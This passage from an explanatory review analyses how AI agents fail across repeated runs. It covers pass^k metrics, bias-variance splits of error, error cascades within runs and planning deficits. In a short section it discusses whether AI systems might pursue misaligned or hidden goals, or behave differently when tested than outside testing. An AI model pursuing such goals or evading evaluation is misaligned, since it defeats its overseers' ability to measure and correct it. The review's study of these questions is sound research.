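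In 48 of the tasks the agent should carry on to the end, in 31 it should stop when a check fails, and in the other 18 it should change course. In these "divert" tasks, a chart shows that the manufacturing process is unstable. The agent should then look for the cause rather than calculate how well the process meets its specification, because that calculation assumes a stable process.

Eleven of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on the divert tasks. That alone is weak evidence of a recurring failure, since an agent with a 25% chance of success on every task would pass all three runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. But such an agent would pass at least one of the three runs on 58% of tasks (its pass@3), while the best actual agent, built on GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on only four of the 18 tasks, or 22%. It passed two of those four in every run. Eight agents failed all 54 of their runs. If the runs were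 independent, the average chance of success for each of these eight was probably below about 5%.

Of the 31 "stop" tasks, Kimi K3 passed 11 at least once but only three every time. GPT-6 Astra passed the same ten on every run and never passed the other 21. Two agents with similar pass@3 scores on the same tasks can therefore differ greatly in how consistently they succeed.

Agents often had the information to avoid the error. In 174 of the first-attempt errors where the agent should have stopped or changed course, its own records listed the failed check, with the correct value, before the analysis that the check ruled out. In one project, inspectors on an electronics line judge circuit boards by eye, and the agent has to check whether their judgements agree with an answer key. Agreement is too low, so the factory rewrites its criteria, but agreement is still too low in a second study. The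 agent should stop there, because the inspectors' reject counts mean little. On their first attempts, all 13 agents calculated both agreement scores correctly and then analysed the reject counts anyway.

The benchmark's scoring is strict, however. An agent that runs a ruled-out analysis fails even if its report warns the reader not to rely on the result, as GPT-6 Astra's report did in the electronics project. Peng and colleagues had quality-control experts review a sample of 32 of these errors. In 17, the final report drew an invalid conclusion or recommended an invalid action. In the other 15, it withheld the bad result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. The proportion of invalid reports was higher, at eight of 12, for errors about process stability, which the divert tasks test. The behaviour does recur, but perhaps a third to a half of the recorded failures would do less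 damage than the scores suggest.

The agents' instructions also affected their accuracy. When the researchers added that ending a project at a failed check counted as completing it, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at points where it should stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, while its accuracy where it should continue fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at 23% with the same added instruction. In a smaller follow-up with paired tasks, stating the statistical rules outright raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 19% to 44%. Astra evidently could stop much more often than it did, so its repeated failure under the original instruction was largely a misjudgement of what the task required.

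### How many failures make a task impossible?

If an agent fails a task on all N runs, its true chance of success may still be well above zero. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on that chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

| Runs, all failed | True chance of success could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |

An agent with a 31% chance of passing a task will fail eight attempts in a row about 5% of the time, so among a hundred tasks of that difficulty, about five would look impossible. Labels such as "never solved" therefore include some tasks that the agent would pass with more tries. Pooling similar tasks helps, as it did with the 54 failures in DMAIC-Bench.

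More runs per task cannot make up for a small number of tasks. In an example by Milletarì and Kundu, a simulated agent makes 20 runs at each of 20 tasks. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the agent's success rate on tasks of that kind. The correct figure is 7.3 points, because another set of 20 tasks might be easier or harder. The same caution applies to differences between models on Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tasks, because they used only 26.

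### Broken tasks and different causes

On some tasks, every agent fails because the answer key is wrong or a test rejects correct programs. OpenAI found such faults in 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used sets of software problems.

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous specifications. The agents' success rates were considerably higher on the remaining tasks, but their consistency did not reliably improve. Consistency scores alone would therefore not have exposed the faulty tasks. When a task fails on every run, an evaluator has to check that a correct solution can pass it. In DMAIC-Bench, a reference solution passes every task, and experts agreed with 39 of the 40 labels they checked at points where the agent should stop or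 change course, so broken tasks are unlikely to explain much of that result.

Whether a failure recurs also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Identical runs all use the same wording of the task, so an agent that fails every time may succeed under another wording. Rabanser and colleagues found that rephrasing the instructions without changing their meaning made many models do worse.

Even when a task is sound, an agent can fail it repeatedly without repeating the same error. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal slip at each step will very probably fail all eight attempts at a 500-step task, and it may make a different mistake at a different step each time. Its pass@8 would be close to zero and the task would look impossible, although the agent can do every step. A different agent might fail all eight attempts because it chose the same unworkable plan at the start. To tell these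 agents apart, an evaluator has to compare what went wrong on each attempt.

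## Splitting agents' errors into bias and variance

An evaluator can learn more from repeated runs by measuring how far each result is from the correct one and how much the results vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this for several language models as part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

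Their method makes the comparison of the two riflemen precise. The distance from the bull's-eye to the centre of a rifleman's shots is his bias, and the scatter of the shots around that centre is his variance. If error means the average squared distance from the bull's-eye, then

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by error "error-incoherence", though "variance share" is a plainer name. It is 0 if an agent makes the same error on every attempt and 1 if its errors vary between attempts but average to zero.

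### Unit tests and multiple-choice questions

Each software bug in SWE-bench comes with unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour of the code. A test scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If a test passes in a fraction m of the runs, its bias² is (1 − m)² and its variance is m(1 − m). Hägele and colleagues average each quantity over a bug's tests, add up the averages over all bugs, and divide the total variance by the total error.

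Some of these tests already pass before the agent changes anything, and check that it doesn't break existing features. The variance share can therefore be well above zero even if the agent fails the task every time. Suppose eight of a task's ten tests pass at the start. The agent never fixes the bug, and in one run out of ten it also breaks the whole program. No run succeeds, but 26% of the agent's error is variance.

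For a multiple-choice question, the measure treats each answer as a set of probabilities over the options. A plain letter puts all the probability on one option. The error is the average of −log f(correct), where f(correct) is the probability that a sample gives to the correct option. Hägele and colleagues then combine the samples into a central answer f̄, by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each option and rescaling so that they add up to 1. This gives

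bias² = −log f̄(correct)

variance = average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, they add 10⁻¹² to every probability. They also tried the Brier score, which uses ordinary averages and squared distances, and found similar trends.

### When a task has only two outcomes

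If each run either passes or fails, the variance share of the error equals the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds with probability p has an error of 1 − p, a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p), and dividing the variance by the error gives p.

| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
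| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

On a single pass/fail task, then, the variance share gives no information beyond the success rate. It is high on easy tasks and low on hard ones, whatever causes the failures. If an agent's only fault is a 1% chance of a fatal slip at each step, its variance share is 90% on a ten-step task and under 1% on a 500-step task. The measure therefore counts almost all of the agent's error on the long task as bias, even though every failure comes from a random slip.

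The measure is more informative over many tasks, where the variance share is the sum of p(1 − p) divided by the sum of 1 − p. This is the chance that a fresh run succeeds at a task the agent has just failed. It is 50% for agent A, which has a 50% chance of success on every task, zero for agent B, which always fails the same half of the tasks, and 17% for the GPT-5-like mix of thirds. It cannot exceed the agent's average success rate, because the agent fails more often on harder tasks.

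Variance's share of the error equals the average success rate multiplied by one minus the between-task share, so it is easy to calculate for the computer-use agents that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested. It is roughly 15% to 25% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.5, so by this measure at least three quarters of their error was bias.

Pass/fail scoring makes failures on very long tasks look like bias, because the variance share of the error cannot exceed the average success rate. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) took a set of embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated space, and lengthened them in several stages. The success rate of GPT-5-mini fell from 93% to 7%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 96% to 4%, so variance made up at most 7% and 4% of their pass/fail error on the longest tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that the variance share rises with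 length, but they scored unit tests and answer options rather than whole tasks.

### Longer runs and more variance

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They collected at least 30 samples for each question. Besides SWE-bench, they used two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and a set of questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance there reflects sensitivity to the prompt rather than chance.

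They sorted the questions by the length of the model's reasoning, or on SWE-bench by the number of actions the agent took, and divided them into equal groups. The variance share rose with length for all the models. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's share started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose slowly. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues call the rise with length their most robust finding.

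Difficulty could explain the pattern, since questions that take longer are usually also harder, but a fall in success rates alone would lower the variance share, as it does in the pass/fail case. On SWE-bench, the agents failed more of the unit tests on tasks that took more actions, and the variance share still rose. An agent that failed a test was therefore more likely to pass it on a fresh run if the task was a longer one. This is evidence that a larger part of the error on longer tasks varies from run to run.

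Another possible reason for the rise is the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, the version that Hägele and colleagues used. Agents fail these tests every time, which lowers the variance share. If agents finish many of the affected tasks quickly because the repair is easy, the effect will be mainly among short runs. Wrong answer keys could do the same on multiple-choice questions, where a model may answer an easy question correctly every time and be marked wrong.

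Guessing can also raise the variance share on hard questions. A model that picks randomly among four options on each attempt has a variance share of about 93% under the KL measure and 50% under the Brier score. If it guesses because it never knows the answer, a permanent gap in knowledge is counted as variance. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by asking the frontier models for a probability for each option. A model that doesn't know the answer can then give 25% to each, which produces no variance. The trend was the same in this format.

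To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, they compared a model's samples on the same question. They split the samples for each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and those for each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. The longer and shorter halves had similar accuracy, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half.

This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that length causes the variance. An agent that slips early may need many extra actions to fix the mistake, so the slip would cause the length. Some questions may also allow many plausible wrong answers after a long argument but only one or two after a short one, whichever model is answering.

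When the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning, the result was the opposite. As they raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy improved and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives models more opportunity to backtrack and correct errors. Unusually long runs are probably mostly a sign of trouble, and cutting them short probably would not make agents more consistent.

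These results come from models available in the summer of 2025, which are now well behind the frontier. Nobody appears to have repeated the SWE-bench measurement on the models of 2026. The closest test of newer models, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), used a different measure. The researchers asked each model 175 short questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, rarely contradicted themselves, and each took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. But the models answered one-off questions without tools, and the researchers chose questions that a consistent model should easily answer the same way each time, so the results are weak evidence about runs with hundreds of actions.

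### Larger models

The effect of model size was mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, the variance share on easy MMLU questions fell as the models got larger. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. The share also rose on the hardest questions in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3 family. The larger models were more accurate in all three families.

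Graham and colleagues object that the KL measure can produce such a rise by itself. With plain letter answers, it counts almost all of the error on a question as variance if the model's most common answer is correct. When they ran made-up answers through the original code, giving the correct answer eight times out of nine produced a variance share of 1.000, while giving the same wrong answer eight times out of nine produced a share of 0.125. As models improve, their most common answer is correct more often, so the variance share rises even if their answers vary less.

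They then reanalysed the original data on the hardest fifth of MMLU with four other measures, such as how often two samples disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families. The Brier score has the same problem, because with two possible answers its variance share equals the success rate, as it does for a pass/fail task.

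Both results can be true. Suppose a small model always fails 40 questions out of 100 and gets another 20 right half the time. A larger model always fails 5 and gets another 10 right half the time. The larger model is inconsistent on half as many questions, but with pass-or-fail scoring, variance makes up 25% of its error, compared with 10% for the small model. The share is higher because consistent errors fall by a larger proportion than inconsistent ones.

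For the same reason, a high variance share is a poor guide to how much bias a system has. A system with a total error of 0.5 and a variance share of 90% has a bias² of 0.05. Another with a total error of 0.02 and a variance share of 50% has a bias² of 0.01, a fifth as much. Hägele and colleagues reply that they set out to measure what kind of errors models make, separately from how many. That is reasonable, but someone who wants to know how often a system will do the same harmful thing also needs to know the absolute amount of bias.

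### A small model trained to pursue a goal

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was a stretched bowl in four dimensions. Each model received its current position as a string of digits and output the next step as more digits. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. After training, each model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, following its own predictions.

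As models got larger, the bias of their end points fell much faster than the variance. The researchers conclude that larger models learn the right target before they learn to reach it reliably. Variance's share of the error also rose over the steps, although for the smallest models it levelled off when they got stuck.

However, the variance in this experiment came from differences between starting points, not between repeated runs from the same point. The models always wrote the most probable digit, so a second run from the same starting point should follow the same path to the same error. Retrying would not help, so these errors behave more like systematic deficits than random slips. The experiment does show that a system can steer towards one fixed target and still have errors that are mostly variance.

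### Averaging several answers

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32, and compared groups of the same size. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers in a group while the bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts for independent samples.

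If 80% of a model's error is variance, for example, averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 10% of the original error. The total error falls to 30% of the original, and variance makes up a third of what remains. Averaging 32 answers brings the total down to 22.5%, but no number of answers can bring it below 20%, because averaging doesn't reduce bias.

That floor applies only to averaged probabilities. A model that is right 90% of the time on a question has some bias left after any amount of averaging, because the average still gives 10% to wrong answers. But the most common of many answers will almost always be right. Agent A has as much bias² as variance on every task, yet retries remove nearly all of its failures. So bias doesn't measure how much of an agent's failure would remain after repetition. Actions are also harder to average than answers, because an agent acting in the world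 often can't return to where it started.

### What bias and variance can't distinguish

Variance can have several quite different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, or in some runs fail to check a file before acting. Graham and colleagues add that variance can arise without any malfunction, when a question has several reasonable readings or the model has no preference between the options. Either of these could explain why Sonnet 4 switches between two answers to a question about being disconnected, an example Hägele and colleagues chose for its high variance.

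These causes call for different remedies, such as repeating an instruction before a risky action, requiring a check, or rewriting the question. Hägele and colleagues say they did not study the mechanisms behind the variance, but they counted how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" while reasoning, as a rough sign of self-correction. They found no clear link between this count and the variance share on GPQA, but a positive link on MMLU.

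Bias has just as many possible causes. A model with the right aim will still give the same wrong answer every time if it has learned a wrong fact, or if it is too weak to do the calculation and falls back on the same shortcut. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for their tasks were well specified, so the bias they measured is probably mostly inability. That bias cannot show how often models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

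They nevertheless conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This goes well beyond the experiments, because inconsistent results don't show that a system has no goal. A poker player who bluffs at random may play the same hand differently each night, but always wants to win money. An agent with a harmful aim could likewise fail in a different way each time because the work is difficult. Hägele and colleagues would expect a system that reliably achieves a wrong outcome to show up as bias. That is right if the evaluator has defined the intended outcome and the system behaves the same way during the test as it does outside it. They acknowledge that hidden and open-ended goals are hard to measure this way, and warn that bias could come to dominate if developers train systems on poorly chosen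 objectives.

The SWE-bench result is the most useful for the question of random slips and systematic deficits, because it concerns agents that take many actions. It suggests that, for the models of 2025, a larger share of the errors in longer work were ones that a fresh run might avoid. It doesn't show that a fresh run would complete the task, since a run can pass one more test and still fail others. It also doesn't show how the errors arose, because one misreading at the start of a run can leave the same tests failing as thirty separate slips along the way.

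## How one mistake leads to more within a run

Thirty errors in a run may all come from one early misreading or may be separate slips, and someone has to judge the run step by step to tell which. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,518 runs and turned many of them into a benchmark, TRAVERSE. They found that agents usually fail to recover from their first mistake, and that one wrong step makes another much more likely.

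### Labelling the steps

Of these runs, 1,851 are computer-use tasks from TerminalBench, in which the agent types commands into a text terminal. Another 565 are software repairs from SWE-bench and its variants, and 102 are analyses of biological data from the BixBench benchmark. The terminal and software runs last about 30 steps on average, though a few reach 200. Their agents use five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in four scaffolds.

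A step counts as wrong if the agent commits to a decision that leads away from a solution and that it could have known was wrong. Reading a file can't be an error because it doesn't commit the agent to anything, but deleting one can. Annotators judge each step by what the agent knew at the time, so a reasonable guess that turns out badly isn't a mistake, and a step that builds on an earlier mistake can still count as correct.

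Two annotators independently looked for the first wrong step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was, which is good for such a difficult judgement. However, at least for the science runs, the annotation tool displayed a language model's suggestions, which may have drawn both annotators towards the same answer.

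Every step in the software and terminal runs has a label adapted from existing datasets, but in the science runs only the first mistake is labeled. Language models sorted 6,967 wrong steps by type and marked each as a root error or a cascade error. The labels from two of these models agreed fairly well on root versus cascade (kappa 0.64) but poorly on the finest types (0.30), so only the broad categories are dependable. The preprint is also unfinished and gives the number of runs as both 2,518 and 2,620, so small differences in its figures deserve little weight.

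### After the first mistake

Annotators located a first mistake in about 1,120 runs. The agent went on to solve the task in 30.5% of these runs, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged the mistake in its later reasoning.

The recovery rate depends heavily on the kind of task. Agents solved 72% of the software tasks in which they had made a mistake, but only 19% of the terminal tasks. The overall rate is low mainly because about three quarters of the runs with mistakes were terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to feedback, because software tests expose errors and confirm repairs, whereas terminal tasks often provide no such check. Software agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases and usually solved the task anyway. Noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery in either domain. In terminal runs, for example, agents recovered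 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they didn't.

Some of the gap probably comes from terminal tasks being harder than software tasks. The study's counts imply that even among runs with no located mistake, about 50% succeeded in terminal tasks, compared with 77% in software.

The same comparison suggests that many of the steps labelled as mistakes in software runs did little harm, since success was only about five points lower in runs that contained one. The source of the labels may partly explain this. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) built one of the study's source datasets, and in successful runs they marked steps that were redundant or that the agent later reverted. If some of those labels carried over, the study counts ordinary trial and error as recovery from a mistake.

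In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single turning point. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually through several weak decisions. The labels can't confirm this, because the counts imply that these runs contain no steps labeled wrong. The annotators may have missed a mistake, or the agent may have failed by leaving something out, as when it makes sensible progress but stops before finishing.

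In 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step was labelled correct. That figure includes runs with no steps labelled wrong, which can't end on a wrong step. Among failed runs with at least one wrong step, about 70% still ended on a step labelled correct.

### Fresh mistakes and inherited ones

The most common errors are often not the ones that start a run's problems. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, make up 45% of all wrong steps but only 24% of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning errors make up 35% of wrong steps and 46% of first mistakes. The language-model judge classed only 35% of faulty actions as root errors, compared with 69% of reasoning errors and 46% of planning errors.

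Root errors, which don't follow from an earlier mistake, fall from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that later errors increasingly result from earlier ones. The fall is partly due to the definition, because a run's first mistake always counts as a root error.

Across all types of error, about 45% of the wrong steps were root errors. Runs with mistakes contained more than six wrong steps on average, so nearly three per run were new mistakes rather than consequences of earlier ones.

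### Bursts of wrong steps

In software runs, 3.0% of steps that follow a correct step are wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that follow a wrong one. In terminal runs, the rates are 5.3% and 58.1%. The simplest model of this pattern is a two-state chain, in which the chance that the next step is wrong depends only on whether the current step is wrong.

If a wrong step leads to another with probability q, a burst of wrong steps lasts 1/(1 − q) steps on average. If a correct step leads to a wrong one with probability p, the average stretch of correct steps lasts 1/p steps. In the long run, the share of wrong steps is p/(p + 1 − q).

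| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one (p) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one (q) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average burst of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Average stretch of correct steps | 33 steps | 19 steps |
| Share of wrong steps, from the chain | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps, from the labels | 4.3% | 10.9% |

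The last two rows agree closely, as they would for any long sequence, because a sequence has to leave bursts about as often as it enters them.

Wrong steps are concentrated in some terminal runs, and 55% of terminal runs contain none. If 10.9% of steps were wrong at random, as the independent-error formula assumes, only about 3% of 31-step terminal runs would contain none. Many of the runs without a wrong step still fail.

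### What outlasts a burst

Bursts this short can't by themselves explain why most runs with a mistake fail. In the terminal chain, a wrong step has less than a 1% chance of being followed by ten more wrong steps in a row. If runs failed only when they ended during a burst, about 11% of terminal runs would fail. In fact, about 64% fail, and 81% of those with a located mistake do.

Some damage must therefore remain after the agent starts taking sensible steps again. For example, the file-conversion agent looked at one example and decided that dates always put the day first. It can go on to write tidy code, fix a syntax error and check that the program runs. Each step may be correct in itself, but the program is still wrong because the agent still holds the false belief. In other cases, an agent may keep following an unworkable plan, or it may have overwritten a file that it needs later.

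A third state, for runs that look normal but can no longer succeed, would fit the results better. Terminal runs with mistakes contain about three bursts on average. If each burst had the same chance of doing lasting damage, that chance would have to be about one in four to lower the success rate from 50% to 19%. For software runs, it would be about one in 25. Both figures are rough. They are probably too high, because hard tasks cause more mistakes and also more failures for other reasons.

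The study doesn't measure which kind of damage lasts longest. Plans and beliefs are likely candidates, since many first mistakes are errors of reasoning or planning, and the most common type of mistake was an overall strategy that couldn't work. Li and colleagues provide some evidence from agents built on the same five models. When they raised the step limit from 40 to 100, agents built on Qwen3-Coder used nearly 80% more text per task, but their success rate rose only from 29% to 32%. Agents built on GPT-5 gained nothing. Li and colleagues report that agents with a wrong early hypothesis often spent the extra steps on redundant exploration and trial-and-error edits.

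### Pooling good and bad runs

Errors could appear to lead to more errors even if none caused another. If some runs go well throughout and others go badly throughout, a wrong step is a sign of a bad run, so the next step is more likely to be wrong too. The same problem arose with hazard rates, where a mixture of easy and hard tasks could look like recovery.

The chain suggests that runs differ. At the chain's rates, fewer than 20% of 31-step terminal runs would have no wrong steps, well below the actual 55%. Variation in run length explains some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

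The study's counts allow a rough estimate of how much of the jump could come from pooling runs with and without mistakes. In terminal runs with mistakes, about 7.5 of 35 steps are wrong, or 22%. If all these runs had the same error rate and their errors fell at random, a step would be wrong 22% of the time after a wrong step and about 10% of the time after a correct one. Pooling alone could therefore produce a twofold jump, but the actual jump is elevenfold. In software runs, under the same assumptions, about 10% of the steps that follow a wrong step would also be wrong, compared with the actual 40%.

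Even compared with all steps after a run's first mistake, steps immediately after a wrong step are about twice as likely to be wrong. The overall error rate after the first mistake is about 31% in terminal runs and 21% in software runs. This is the fairest baseline if bad runs go well until their first mistake and badly from then on, as they may.

This doesn't show that one mistake leads to another, because bad runs also differ from one another. If most of the wrong steps came from a few runs in which the agent was stuck, pooling could still produce the 58%. A better test compares each run only with itself. Lee (2026) did this in *Capable but Unreliable*, using about 35,000 pairs of consecutive tool calls from Toolathlon, a benchmark of realistic tasks such as managing email, calendars and spreadsheets. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used,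 and counted a call to any other tool as off-path. Within the same run, an off-path call raised the chance that the next call was also off-path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%.

Lee's result can't come from pooling good and bad runs, but it is only indirect evidence about errors. An unusual tool isn't necessarily the wrong one, and an agent may have good reason to use it several times. The effect was almost as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7).

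The labels may also exaggerate the clustering. In failed runs, Li and colleagues' annotators started from the failing test and worked backwards, looking at each point for the earlier decision that had caused the problem. This method is useful for finding a root error, but it encourages annotators to mark a connected chain of steps and perhaps to overlook unrelated slips elsewhere. Differences between runs and the labelling method together probably account for much of the elevenfold jump, though they seem unlikely to account for all of it.

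Lee also disputes that failures usually begin with one early mistake. Successful and failed runs at the same task stayed about equally close to the usual set of tools for the first half of the run, and differed clearly only towards the end. Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually. In TRAVERSE, by contrast, the median first mistake in terminal runs comes at about step 7, and the median length of those runs is 24 steps. Both findings may be right, because Lee's measure only records which tools an agent uses. An agent that misreads a date format would open the same files and run the same programs as one that reads it correctly.

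### Errors in the context

An experimenter can avoid the pooling problem by choosing where the errors go. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Only execution could go wrong, because the researchers supplied both the plan (the list of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary).

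A turn counted as correct if the model correctly updated its own previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make the next step wrong. Suppose the total should be 40 but the model has reported 50. If the next word is worth 7, an answer of 57 counts as correct.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error when it had to answer directly. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. They struggled when they had to do both while keeping track of the total.

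Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. This could have been because the context, the text the model reads before answering, was getting longer, or because it contained more of the model's own errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers they had written, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning.

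Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a long series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. The same tendency helps a model copy the format of correct examples in its instructions.

Larger models could carry out more turns, and those with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate on turn 100 when the history was correct. But self-conditioning still affected these models, and their accuracy fell as the share of errors in their history rose.

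Hiding all but the most recent turns helped the model keep going for longer. This works here because the model needs only the last total and the dictionary, whereas a software agent may need something it read fifty steps ago. Asking models to recheck their total on every turn was less successful. The Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

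### Thinking models and later work

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models think, meaning write out extended reasoning before each answer, as they had been trained to do. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest this is because the training rewards correct results rather than likely continuations, and because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Asking the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step didn't stop self-conditioning.

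Thinking also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words' values a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed only a few when it answered directly, while R1, its thinking counterpart, managed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and the task is much simpler than real work.

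Agents still have many chances to copy their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues searched another team's annotated failures on three agent benchmarks for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimated that something like self-conditioning contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household-task benchmark ALFWorld. They warn that such judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it still holds the same false belief, which would look much the same in the record.

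Later work is less encouraging about reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the context of 11 models and tested them on eight kinds of reasoning task. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the new errors were similar in structure to the old ones. The effect remained when the models received outside feedback, and even when they had correctly checked the earlier attempt themselves. Training models to fall back on a different approach, or cleaning up the context, only partly restored performance.

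*Contextual Drag* doesn't necessarily contradict the result for Qwen3. In the running-total task, the old errors were bare numbers, and a model that thought afresh had no reason to reuse them. A failed attempt at a reasoning problem contains a line of argument that a model can follow again. An agent's history seems closer to the second case because it includes earlier plans, commands and explanations. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a study of the same Qwen3 models on trivial steps, accepts that thinking removes self-conditioning but points to another source of error. Pai and Xian had found that models lost track of the current round over 196 dependent tool calls when the count was only implicit. In the new study, the counter stayed correct when the model wrote it out.

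TRAVERSE can't show how much of the clustering in real runs comes from self-conditioning. Two of its five main models, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2, don't think in this sense, so a breakdown by model would help. A more direct test would copy a run just after a mistake and continue it twice, once with the mistake removed from the history and once with only the damaged files restored.

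## Gaps in planning and in modelling the environment

An experimenter can test whether an early decision ruined a run by replacing that decision and letting the agent continue. This tests planning more directly than labelling finished runs does. Reasoning and planning errors made up nearly half of the first mistakes in TRAVERSE, but a bad plan is still a random slip if a fresh run would probably start with a better one. An agent has a planning deficit at a task if it commits to the same wrong early choice on most runs and supplying the right choice removes most of its failures.

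### A test for planning deficits

Suppose an agent makes a wrong early choice with probability w. If its chance of success is a after the wrong choice and b after the right one, then overall

success = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Suppose two agents always fail after a wrong choice and succeed 80% of the time after the right one. The first chooses wrongly in nine runs out of ten, so it succeeds 8% of the time. The second chooses wrongly in one run out of ten and succeeds 72% of the time. Forcing the right choice raises both rates to 80%, but only the first agent has a planning deficit. Five tries with a perfect verifier would raise its success rate to just 34%, while the second agent would almost always succeed at least once.

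If b is also low, the right choice makes little difference and the agent fails mostly for other reasons. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, for example, models lost track of a running total even though the researchers had given them the plan.

The experimenter could open all the examples for the file-conversion agent that opens only one, and then let it write the program. Doing part of the agent's work might help a little even if its plans were good. As a control, the experimenter could instead do an equally large part of the task that the agent rarely gets wrong, and check that this helps much less.

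The same method can reveal a gap in an agent's world model. If the agent fails because its model lacks a rule about how the environment behaves, giving it that rule should remove the failure.

### Greedy choice

One explanation for wrong early choices is that agents don't look far enough ahead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that a language model reasoning step by step acts greedily, taking whichever action looks most promising at the moment. They use the term "myopic trap" for an action that looks good now but leads to a bad outcome.

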